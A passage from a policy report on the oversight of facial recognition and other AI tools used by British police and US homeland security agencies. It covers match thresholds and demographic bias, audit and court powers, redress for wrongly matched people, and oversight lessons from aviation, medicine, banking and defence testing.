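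Many of the missing results, which police described as lost leads, were probably wrong matches. If the new threshold was about 0.90 and the software still found 92% of the culprits who were in the database, a return rate of 14% would mean that the culprit was in the database in at most about 15% of searches. The old return rate was 56%, so about 41% of searches would previously have returned only the wrong people.

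That calculation assumes pictures as sharp and close-up as the laboratory's. Blurred CCTV stills of the right person get lower scores, so the higher threshold may have removed many real leads too. Police could have checked by repeating the searches at both thresholds for 1,000 old cases in which other evidence had identified the culprit. Few forces seem to have had the records to do this.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if police accept its biases. Police say that trained staff review every match, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many innocent people officers had questioned, and experiments show that reviewers miss many wrong matches. The council could have kept the higher threshold for ordinary cases and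 allowed the lower one for murders and missing children, with a second reviewer for every match scoring between the two.

The regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office published the laboratory's report that December and said police had reissued their training and guidance.

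#### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same pictures. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found the right person in all 3,513 searches where that person was in the database and returned nobody in the 3,914 searches where they weren't, so its accuracy was the same for every group.

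This is a large improvement, but the bias could return if the threshold changes. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 2,010, wrong matches rose to 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences between demographic groups weren't statistically significant. When it raised the threshold to 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

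The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.08% even though the test found no errors in 3,914 searches. Under NIST's model, that could mean wrong matches in about 8% of searches of the full database. The true figure may well be far lower, but the Home Office needs to measure it with real CCTV pictures before choosing a threshold. It should also agree in advance how police could change the threshold, since forces may again ask for more leads.

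The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026. In November the inspectorate still described the algorithm as yet to be introduced, and recommended that the new national system be ready by December 2027. It also found, according to LBC, that some custody photographs police should have deleted were still searchable, which needlessly exposes the people pictured to wrong matches.

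### Triggers agreed in advance

The police chiefs had to decide what to do about the bias while forces were complaining about lost leads. It is easier to set a fair limit before anyone knows which side it will favour. For a force that scans about 90,000 faces a month, the triggers might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Step | Trigger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Two false alerts in a month, or a seeded hit rate ten points below the approved one | Any operator can require it |
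| Restrict to serious cases, with a second reviewer | No explanation after 14 days, or a clear difference between groups | The senior officer responsible for the system |
| Pause | A wrongful arrest after an alert, an unannounced software change, or missing logs | The commander on site, or a safety officer outside the project |
| Withdraw | No fix after 90 days, or too few useful results by an agreed date | The chief constable, on advice from an independent board |

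Trigger thresholds should be based on the system's normal performance. At Essex Police's rate before the pause, two or more false alerts in a month would happen by chance about once in ten years, so they would be a strong signal. At the laboratory's rate, they would happen in nearly half of all months, and staff would soon ignore the trigger.

Under Essex Police's procedure, a superintendent normally authorises a deployment, and a chief officer can veto it. If an inspector authorises an urgent deployment, a superintendent can order it to stop immediately. The force paused deployments in August 2025, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that it did so before the regulator's audit, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. That is to its credit, because waiting for an outsider to order a pause may expose thousands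 more people to the fault.

One person should be able to pause a system, but restarting it should require more than one person's decision. In Essex, a mistaken pause of a week means a few missed arrests, at about 2.6 per deployment, and police can still look for the same people by other means. Before anyone switches off an emergency call system, however, staff need a working manual method. Before a restart, the agency should identify the cause, repeat the test that the system failed and have somebody outside the project approve the result. If people complain that a safer setting produces fewer matches, somebody should measure how many of the lost matches were right, and the safer setting should stay in place until then.

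## Outside audit and redress for people affected

Rules for pausing a system depend on the agency admitting that something is wrong. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their database software for more than a year before the data protection regulator did. Outside bodies can catch problems that an agency misses or does not disclose, but most only read its records. Few test how well a system works, and even fewer can stop an agency from using it.

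### What each body can see, demand and stop

Each large US department has an inspector general, who works inside it but reports to both its head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.

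| Body | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | By law, nearly all the department's records, plus the results of its own tests | A written response, normally within 90 days | Nothing |
| GAO | Records and staff across federal agencies | A response to its recommendations | Nothing |
| PCLOB | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones | Nothing; it gives advice | Nothing |
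| ICO | How an organisation handles personal data | Access, and changes to unlawful practices | Unlawful use of personal data |
| Court | What the two sides submit | Evidence relevant to the case | Unlawful use by the agency in the case |
| Legislature | What agencies and witnesses give its committees | Testimony and documents | Any use, by changing the law or withholding money |

These powers can be much weaker in practice. The DHS inspector general has a right to all the department's records, with two exceptions. Congress can expressly bar him from a record, and the Secretary can restrict or end an audit to protect national security if she gives him her reasons in writing. In March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress that DHS had used neither exception but had blocked him anyway. His letter, attached to one from Senator Peters (2026), lists 11 cases. CBP wouldn't let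 his staff into TECS, its border screening database. TSA gave them extracts from Secure Flight, its passenger screening system, but no way to validate them. ICE ended their access to its enforcement database after about ten years.

According to Cuffari, the department's general counsel wanted more justification for each request and warned of "fishing expeditions". An agency has a legitimate interest in knowing who looks at sensitive data, but auditors who see only the extracts it selects can't tell what it left out.

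Cuffari's office also lost about 100 staff between 2024 and 2026, according to Federal News Network, while ICE hired more than 10,000 people in 2025.

Legislators often decide what auditors examine. In November 2024 a bipartisan group of senators asked the inspector general to examine TSA's facial recognition, and two months later Republican leaders of a House committee asked GAO for a review, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Congress could also set the rules itself. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* describes a bill that would make a check by a human officer the default at airports and allow facial recognition only for passengers who opt in.

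### Paperwork and performance

Suppose auditors want to know whether a police force's face-matching system is fair. In a paperwork audit, they check whether the force has an equality assessment, whether a senior officer signed it and whether staff were trained. In a performance audit, they run volunteers' pictures through the system, or check how many of 200 randomly chosen past matches were correct.

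A paperwork audit is cheaper than testing the system, and it can uncover serious problems, such as missing logs that would make a later test impossible. But even if a force keeps excellent records, its system may still miss half the people it is meant to find.

Audits of AI have mostly been limited to reviewing documents, but auditors can also test systems directly. In an audit of CBP's computer network that ended in December 2025, the inspector general's staff read documents, interviewed officials and ran penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, according to FedScoop.

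#### DHS's management of AI

In January 2025 the DHS inspector general published a report on the department's AI governance with 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DHS had an AI strategy but no plan for carrying it out. Its Privacy Office had no formal way to prioritize privacy reviews or track whether they were finished, and its civil rights office had only a draft method for assessing AI risks. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* adds that the department had limited evidence for its claim that it was following federal AI rules.

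That last finding is a good reason to distrust a "yes" in the DHS inventory. But the auditors don't seem to have measured how often any face-matching, scoring or translation tool was wrong.

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, with practices grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assessed DHS's AI for cybersecurity against 11 of these practices. DHS's AI inventory listed two such tools, but officials said one wasn't AI. The other finds personal information in reports of cyber threats so that DHS doesn't share it unnecessarily. For this tool, DHS had fully adopted four of the practices and partly adopted five. It had not recorded where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether they were reliable.

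By January 2025 DHS had satisfied GAO on all eight recommendations. Staff now check the rate of false detections every month, which is an improvement, though GAO's public follow-up doesn't give the rate. The evidence on data is less convincing, because DHS wrote a document describing the reports that partners send to the tool, and these aren't obviously the same as the data used to develop it. An agency can close a recommendation that asks for a document just by writing one. The audit covered only one cybersecurity tool, so it isn't evidence about DHS's facial recognition or risk scores.

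#### Airport identity machines

The inspector general's September 2026 audit of TSA went further by including performance tests. TSA's newer identity machines scan a passenger's licence or passport and compare the photograph with the face on camera. By April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 of them at over 250 airports.

Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* describes the public summary. In normal use, the machines deleted passengers' data promptly. But when the supplier's staff fixed or upgraded a machine, they could copy images of licences and passports without TSA's knowledge. TSA had no clear policy on this access, didn't track what the supplier took and couldn't confirm that the supplier deleted the copies properly. The summary contains no allegation of misuse and doesn't give the number of passengers affected.

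PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025) came out about six years after the board opened its review. The board's staff had called the machines' normal operation a "nearly ideal case of data protection", but had also asked for access logs and audits. A 2019 breach should also have alerted TSA. Thieves obtained 184,000 images of travellers from a CBP pilot, according to Biometric Update's *CBP biometric pilot data breached from Perceptics winds up on dark web*. The inspector general's recommendations after the breach went to CBP, which is a separate agency from TSA.

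In the performance tests, undercover staff presented fraudulent identification at checkpoints. The inspector general made three findings and six recommendations, and TSA rejected one of the recommendations. The test results are classified (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*), so the public can't tell what share of fake IDs the checkpoints catch. Such tests also wouldn't show how often the machines reject honest passengers.

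Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* concludes that the screening's effectiveness is still hard to evaluate. TSA has asked for $41 million for the machines in the 2027 budget, to help it finish the rollout in 2029 instead of 2042.

Another audit concerns biometric data in immigration enforcement. Cuffari told two senators that it would examine how DHS collects, manages, shares and secures the data. That should cover ICE's face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, but the stated aim doesn't include checking how often its matches are wrong.

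#### Police facial recognition in England and Wales

By August 2026, the ICO had published five audits of police facial recognition, one covering South Wales and Gwent police together and one each for Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The ICO made 107 recommendations in these audits, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. The forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted the rest, Biometric Update reports. The ICO can order an audit, but it did these with the forces' consent and agreed the scope of the first one with the forces beforehand, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*.

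The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes how auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations. They gave both forces the top rating, "high" assurance, and the main improvements they asked for included consistent retention periods and better version control for documents. The audit's scope included whether the systems' design "meets expectations of fairness and accuracy", but the report describes no accuracy test.

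The ICO gave Greater Manchester Police only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the Police National Database. This finding is useful because officers without a policy have little to guide them when a match is doubtful. The ICO told forces to check their systems' accuracy, but it could have asked for the results before giving a rating. In research the ICO commissioned, 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors in regulating police facial recognition, more than named any other factor.

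This kind of audit can miss some errors, as the Essex case shows. The force's data protection assessment had recorded one false match in 383,000 scans, but only the Cambridge test showed how many people the cameras missed. The ICO did tell the force to reduce the risks before it resumed using the cameras.

A sixth audit, of the Metropolitan Police, followed in November 2026. Three of its 18 recommendations on retrospective searches were urgent, and the ICO could not confirm that investigators followed the rules on deleting the images they used for searches. The ICO still rated the force "reasonable", according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Because a "reasonable" rating can accompany urgent recommendations, the ratings are best read alongside the recommendations.

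### What a court can do

A court can declare a system unlawful even if auditors have approved it. Ed Bridges lost his case against South Wales Police in 2019 but won on appeal the next year. The appeal court found that the force had given officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists, had failed to investigate possible bias, and had carried out an inadequate data protection assessment.

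The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this understandable, but held that it didn't relieve the force of its own duty to look for bias. Other forces can use that ruling when they negotiate with suppliers.

The court declared the use unlawful but did not ban the technology. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and later resumed deployments. Such a judgment can lead a force to write better rules, but it doesn't establish whether the software works.

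Courts also depend on the arguments and evidence the two sides bring. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's facial-recognition policy because it limited officers' discretion in a way that South Wales Police's policy had not. On race, the court said it had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge", according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the cameras treat ethnic groups equally, and the court left room for a claim with better evidence.

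A legal challenge can lead to a change in policy even if it fails in court. The force reviewed its rules after Shaun Thompson, the community worker whom the cameras mistook for his brother, began the action with the director of Big Brother Watch. In September 2024 it stopped putting people on watchlists merely because they were victims or associates of somebody else on the list, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*. Thompson said he would appeal the court's decision.

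### Britain's planned watchdog

In November 2026 the British government announced a new independent watchdog and a law on police facial recognition. The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The government would also consult the watchdog when writing a legal code of practice.

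The watchdog could apparently stop deployments only through the courts. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that "in extreme cases" the watchdog could take enforcement action that leads to a court injunction. A judge can grant an urgent injunction within days, but only on evidence. The watchdog therefore needs the power to run its own tests, or it will have to rely on the police force's records. It would be safer to let the watchdog order a short pause itself, subject to review by a judge.

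The government also promises rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The announcement does not specify who would run them, how large a difference between groups would count as a failure or whether a software update would require a new test. It describes the new algorithm for retrospective searches as "without bias". The National Physical Laboratory's results support that description at some thresholds but not all, so a test result should count only if it was obtained at the threshold police use.

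The law should also require tests with each force's own cameras. It should require a minimum hit rate too, because a system that misses half the people it should identify in every group could still pass a bias test.

The watchdog could also check official claims about benefits. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months, and cites a 10.5% fall in crime from the previous year. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

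### One wrong match, from notice to compensation

Thompson had some advantages in seeking redress. He knew what had happened, because police put up signs near live cameras and officers stopped him on the spot. He also had experienced lawyers and a campaign group behind him. He showed the officers bank cards and a passport but couldn't convince them that the software was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment on the Met police’s use of live facial*. By April 2026, about two years later, the force had paid him a settlement.

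Suppose a retrospective search wrongly matches another man to a burglar on CCTV. A witness then picks him out of a line-up. Police arrest him at home, hold him overnight and let him go when his employer confirms he was at work, but nobody tells him about the software match.

He first needs to be told that software was involved. Otherwise, he will probably blame the witness. The police may not be able to tell him later, because forces have kept poor records of these searches. The EU's AI Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but police can follow separate rules that let them delay or withhold the information.

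Next he needs the record. British law lets him ask the police for his personal data, though they can withhold anything that would harm an investigation. If he asks only about his arrest, he may get a custody record that mentions only the witness. To challenge the match, he needs the original image, the list of candidates, the scores and the threshold, and he is unlikely to ask for these if he doesn't know they exist.

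Somebody who didn't make the first decision should then review the match, using evidence other than the matched man's face. If he doesn't know about the search, he can't tell the reviewer that the witness chose him from a line-up built around a lookalike. Even people who do know may have nobody to ask, as with Mobile Fortify in January 2026.

Correcting the records is hard. The man's picture was already in the police database, or the search could not have returned it. His arrest adds a newer picture, which may match future CCTV stills better. In 2012 the High Court told the Metropolitan Police that it had months, not years, to revise its policy on keeping custody photographs. About 14 years later, the ICO found that another force was still keeping pictures of people who had not been charged or convicted for too long, according to Sampson's *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police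 oversight boards*.

An error about a traveller can spread because border, airline screening and immigration systems share data. An agency should record everyone it sends a match to, send each of them the correction and ask for confirmation. It should then repeat the original search to check that the wrong match has gone. Travellers can't check any of this themselves, and even the DHS inspector general couldn't get direct access to two of the main databases.

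Finally, the man may deserve compensation. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles from his home, and he planned to sue Thames Valley Police, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Choudhury knew about the facial recognition match. The man in the example might have a good claim for wrongful arrest, but a lawyer who didn't know about the match could easily drop it on learning that a witness had identified him. In Britain, a human rights claim normally has to start within a year, so the man could also find out about the match too late.

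All these steps depend on notice, so an agency should tell anyone it stops, arrests or turns away after a match that it used software, and how to challenge the result. If this would endanger an investigation, the agency could wait, say, six months and ask a judge for any longer delay. Some people will still never complain, so outside auditors should also check a random sample of matches each year and contact anyone harmed by a mistake.

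### Secrecy and disclosure

Agencies have good reasons to keep some results secret. If a report revealed which fake licences fool airport machines, people could use that information to board flights under false names. But secrecy can also hide a fault from the people who have to fix it.

Two sets of undercover tests at US checkpoints had very different results. In 2015 the inspector general, John Roth, classified the details but publicly called the results "troubling and disappointing". Roth (2016) said TSA began making changes well before the audit was final.

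After tests in 2025, investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. DHS let only 13 people see a key finding, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The final report came out that November. By March 2026, TSA had still not told the inspector general whether it agreed, although DHS Secretary Kristi Noem had told lawmakers that all the recommendations were in place.

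The best way to audit a secret system is to use auditors with security clearance. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration of Artificial* (2024) explains that a law for the 2023 financial year requires inspectors general to audit how US intelligence agencies adopt AI. These audits matter because those agencies are exempt from the usual checks on high-impact AI. But clearance isn't enough if the agency under review controls access. DHS's intelligence office refused for months to complete the last formality that would let Cuffari see material about threats to people the Secret Service protects, even though another intelligence agency had already approved his access.

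Auditors can also publish a redacted report. The TSA summary gives the number of findings but not how serious they are, which makes the number nearly useless. It could have stated how many tests the auditors ran and whether the checkpoints met a standard set in advance, without describing the fake documents. If even that would help an attacker, TSA could fix the problem first and then publish the result by a fixed date.

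The risk of publishing an error rate depends on the type of error. Knowing the rate of false alerts doesn't help someone avoid detection, so agencies have little excuse for withholding it. A low hit rate might encourage a few wanted people to risk passing the cameras, but they couldn't use it to work out how to avoid them. Only auditors should see which disguises worked or where the cameras have blind spots.

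Some agencies already publish more than this. Essex Police has released results from both of its studies at a range of thresholds (*LFR understanding the results*, 2026), and the Home Office has published the threshold it used at Holyhead. TSA could start by publishing the share of honest passengers its machines wrongly reject, overall and for each ethnic group, as those figures would not help anyone with a fake passport.

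## Practices from aviation, medicine, banking and defence

Aviation, medicine, banking and defence have long checked products whose makers want approval and whose users would rather not publicise failures. Border and police agencies could copy other practices from them besides safety cases. But each practice depends on conditions that may hold in an airline but not in a police force, such as somebody noticing when a failure has happened.

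### Aviation

#### Certification

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must work out how each system could fail and classify each failure by how much harm it could do. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A failure that only adds to the crew's workload is allowed to happen far more often.

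Engineers can't fly an aircraft for billions of hours to measure its failure rate, so they calculate the rate from the failure records of parts such as pumps and sensors, and from the number of backups. A face-matching model has no parts with known failure rates, and its errors aren't independent. If it wrongly matches a lookalike today, it will probably do so again tomorrow. Aviation regulators haven't solved this problem either, and Europe's began consulting on rules for trustworthy AI only in November 2025.

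Agencies can still copy the practice of ranking hazards by severity. A false match might delay someone for a minute at a passport gate, lead to a street stop or put them in jail for weeks, and the worse outcomes need more safeguards. The rule that no single fault should cause serious harm would mean that police can't arrest anyone on resemblance alone, however many people have looked at the pictures.

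Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX missed a dangerous flaw in its MCAS software, which could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, pilots faced several alarms at once and lost control, and 346 people died. US investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out those alarms. Agencies make a similar assumption when they rely on officers to catch an AI system's mistakes without testing whether they can do so in realistic conditions.

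#### Confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting themselves to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes names from the reports and sends out warnings about hazards. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

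NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that staff will admit mistakes to somebody they trust. It is harder to tell how many crashes the reports have prevented. US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, but better equipment and training explain part of that record. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

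A police version of pilots' incident reporting could collect near misses, such as a match to someone who turns out to have been in prison at the time of the crime. An organisation outside the force would need to run it. Officers have less reason to report than pilots do, because a pilot may face the same hazard again, while a bad match puts someone other than the officer at risk of arrest.

When a wrong match leads to an arrest, the scheme could still keep the officer's name secret, but the match has to stay in the case file. The person arrested may be entitled to compensation, and US prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps a defendant.

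#### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US air crashes. It doesn't regulate airlines or run air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration does both, so it may share the blame for a crash. The NTSB can't order changes, but it publishes its recommendations, and the government must reply to them within 90 days. The board says recipients adopt more than 80% of them. Courts can't admit its reports as evidence in damages cases, which helps investigators focus on causes rather than blame.

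In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB had found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet between them vertically. In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the danger. After the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation, the FAA permanently closed that stretch of the helicopter route. Agencies that collect better logs could make the same mistake if nobody has the job of looking for patterns in them.

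The closest equivalent in American criminal justice is a sentinel event review, in which police, prosecutors and defence lawyers together examine a wrongful conviction or similar failure without trying to assign blame. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, has supported trials of these reviews for more than a decade. The reviews are voluntary, so a police force can decline to take part even when its own conduct most needs explaining.

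#### Why crashes are visible

An airline can't hide a crash, because there is wreckage, a list of everyone on board and usually two recorders that show what the aircraft and crew did. A wrongful stop looks like any other stop, and usually only the force that made it has a record of it. A missed suspect may leave no record.

An investigator of AI errors would therefore need something else to trigger an inquiry. The law could require police to notify the investigator whenever they release someone without charge, or prosecutors drop a case, after a facial recognition match. Some of these people will be guilty, but the investigator can identify which cases involved an error.

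Misses are harder to find. When officers arrest a wanted person by other means near a deployment, they could check whether that person had passed the cameras, as long as the force had not yet deleted the footage. This would reveal only some of the misses.

### Medicine

#### Evidence before approval

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI medical devices in the United States. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 of them by mid-2025. Most had not been through the kind of clinical trial that new drugs need. Their makers usually show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often by testing it on stored scans.

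*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, examined 950 devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls. This supports testing devices on patients before authorisation, although companies that skip such tests may also be careless in other ways that lead to recalls.

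Clinical trials can also show whether an accurate tool helps in practice. In Copenhagen, software for detecting cardiac arrest was more accurate than the dispatchers, but its alerts made little measurable difference to their work. Police forces could run similar trials now, without a regulator.

They shouldn't copy the equivalence rule, as Essex Police in effect did when it justified its Corsight threshold with tests of NEC's software.

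#### Reports of harm

Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors don't. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety. A few products accounted for nearly all the reports, and many reports lacked basic information. The system is also better suited to reporting a broken part than a gradual decline in a model's accuracy.

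The reports that do arrive can be hard to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving a sinus surgery navigation system before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports are unconfirmed. By the time of the later ones, the system had also been on sale for longer and was probably in more operating theatres. Its current owner denies any link between the AI and injuries. Without the number of operations and an investigation of each case, nobody can tell whether the AI made surgery more dangerous.

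Registries of artificial joints avoid part of this problem by recording every operation. Australia's registry showed that patients given DePuy's ASR, a metal hip, needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. A police force could likewise record every search and its outcome to calculate how often matches are wrong.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Medicine is therefore a better model for gathering evidence before approval than for monitoring afterwards, at least for AI.

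Agencies can keep a register of searches now, but compulsory reports to an outsider would need a law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. This duty will probably have little effect on police systems before December 2027, when the main high-risk rules apply. Even then, police won't have to give the provider sensitive operational data, so it may have too little information to find the cause of an incident.

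#### Changes approved in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what harm the changes could do. For example, the maker might plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner. If the new version meets the agreed limits, the maker can release it without another application. Otherwise, the maker must keep the old version or apply again.

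This avoids having to either freeze the software or let the supplier change it at will. Congress wrote the plans into law only in December 2022, and there is little evidence yet on whether they make patients safer. The plans also depend on the maker running the agreed tests honestly.

A border agency could put a similar plan in its contract. For example, the supplier could change how the software handles poor light if the new version passed the agency's test on faces the supplier had never seen. Any change to the software's purpose would need new approval. Unlike a device maker, the agency would be approving its own plan, so someone outside the project should agree the limits on changes.

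### Banking

#### The old guidance and the new

Banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. For 15 years, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. Banks kept an inventory of their models, had each model checked by people who hadn't built it, and compared its forecasts with what happened.

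SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Anyone who cites banking as an example of strict model checks should know how much has changed:

- **Force.** The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
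- **Size.** They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- **Scope.** It leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them.
- **Independence.** In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the quality of a check depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

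Keeping an inventory of models, validating them and comparing their outputs with outcomes all remain good practice. Banks normally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent need prevents that, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and explaining its limitations to the people concerned.

#### Who can challenge a model

Both versions call for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who can get a model changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which retains the 2011 text, says that such criticism requires incentives, competence and influence. Critics have a stronger incentive if they are separate from the developers and their pay rewards finding faults.

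This is a better test of a reviewer than a "yes" beside "independent review" in an inventory. ICE named its Chief AI Officer as the independent reviewer of the Hurricane Score. That official has influence and may have the expertise, but federal policy also makes Chief AI Officers responsible for promoting AI. A statistician from another agency would have a better incentive, but perhaps too little influence to stop the tool.

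The FDIC also warns that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. British police forces complained when a higher threshold gave them fewer matches, but many of the extra matches at the lower threshold were probably wrong. User complaints are therefore a poor substitute for validation.

#### Forecasts and outcomes

International banking rules offer an example of comparing forecasts with outcomes. A bank that models its trading risk forecasts a daily loss that its actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a trading year of 250. If losses exceed the forecast on five to nine days, the bank generally has to hold more capital. At ten or more, regulators presume the model is wrong. If the model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of five or more such days in a year is about 11%, and the chance of ten or more is only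 about 0.03%.

Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so outsiders have little evidence of how many losses the checks prevent. Validation did not stop JPMorgan Chase from losing about $6.2 billion on trades in London in 2012, after it adopted a model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk, was already in force, but the bank's reviewers had approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average.

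Banks also have advantages that security agencies lack. A borrower repays or defaults, so the bank eventually learns whether its forecast was right, at least for the people it lent to. The bank loses its own money when the model is wrong, whereas a police force doesn't lose money each time its cameras miss someone. Government examiners can also inspect the bank's work on site.

Security agencies can still use all three practices. DHS already publishes an inventory, which most banks don't, but few of its entries include a result from an independent check or a comparison with outcomes. For police and border agencies, the 2011 emphasis on separating reviewers from developers is safer than the 2026 version, because no outside examiner regularly tests how rigorous their reviews are.

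### Defence

The American armed services want the weapons they have spent years developing, so they are not the best judges of whether those weapons work. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress, not to the service buying the weapon, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

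By law, the Pentagon can't put a major weapon into full production until it has completed realistic operational tests and its director of operational testing has reported on them. Soldiers operate the weapon in these tests, not the manufacturer's engineers. In 1985 the Defense Secretary cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after tests showed that it offered little improvement on older weapons. The cancellation shows that a test can stop a project with powerful supporters, though one case doesn't establish how much the testing office saves overall.

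#### The office after the cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and end its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 or 126, depending on the count | 45 in January 2026 |
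| Weapons programmes overseen | 265 in the 2024 financial year | 173 in 2025 |
| Budget | $348.7 million in 2025 | $336.1 million in 2026; $112.4 million requested for 2027 |

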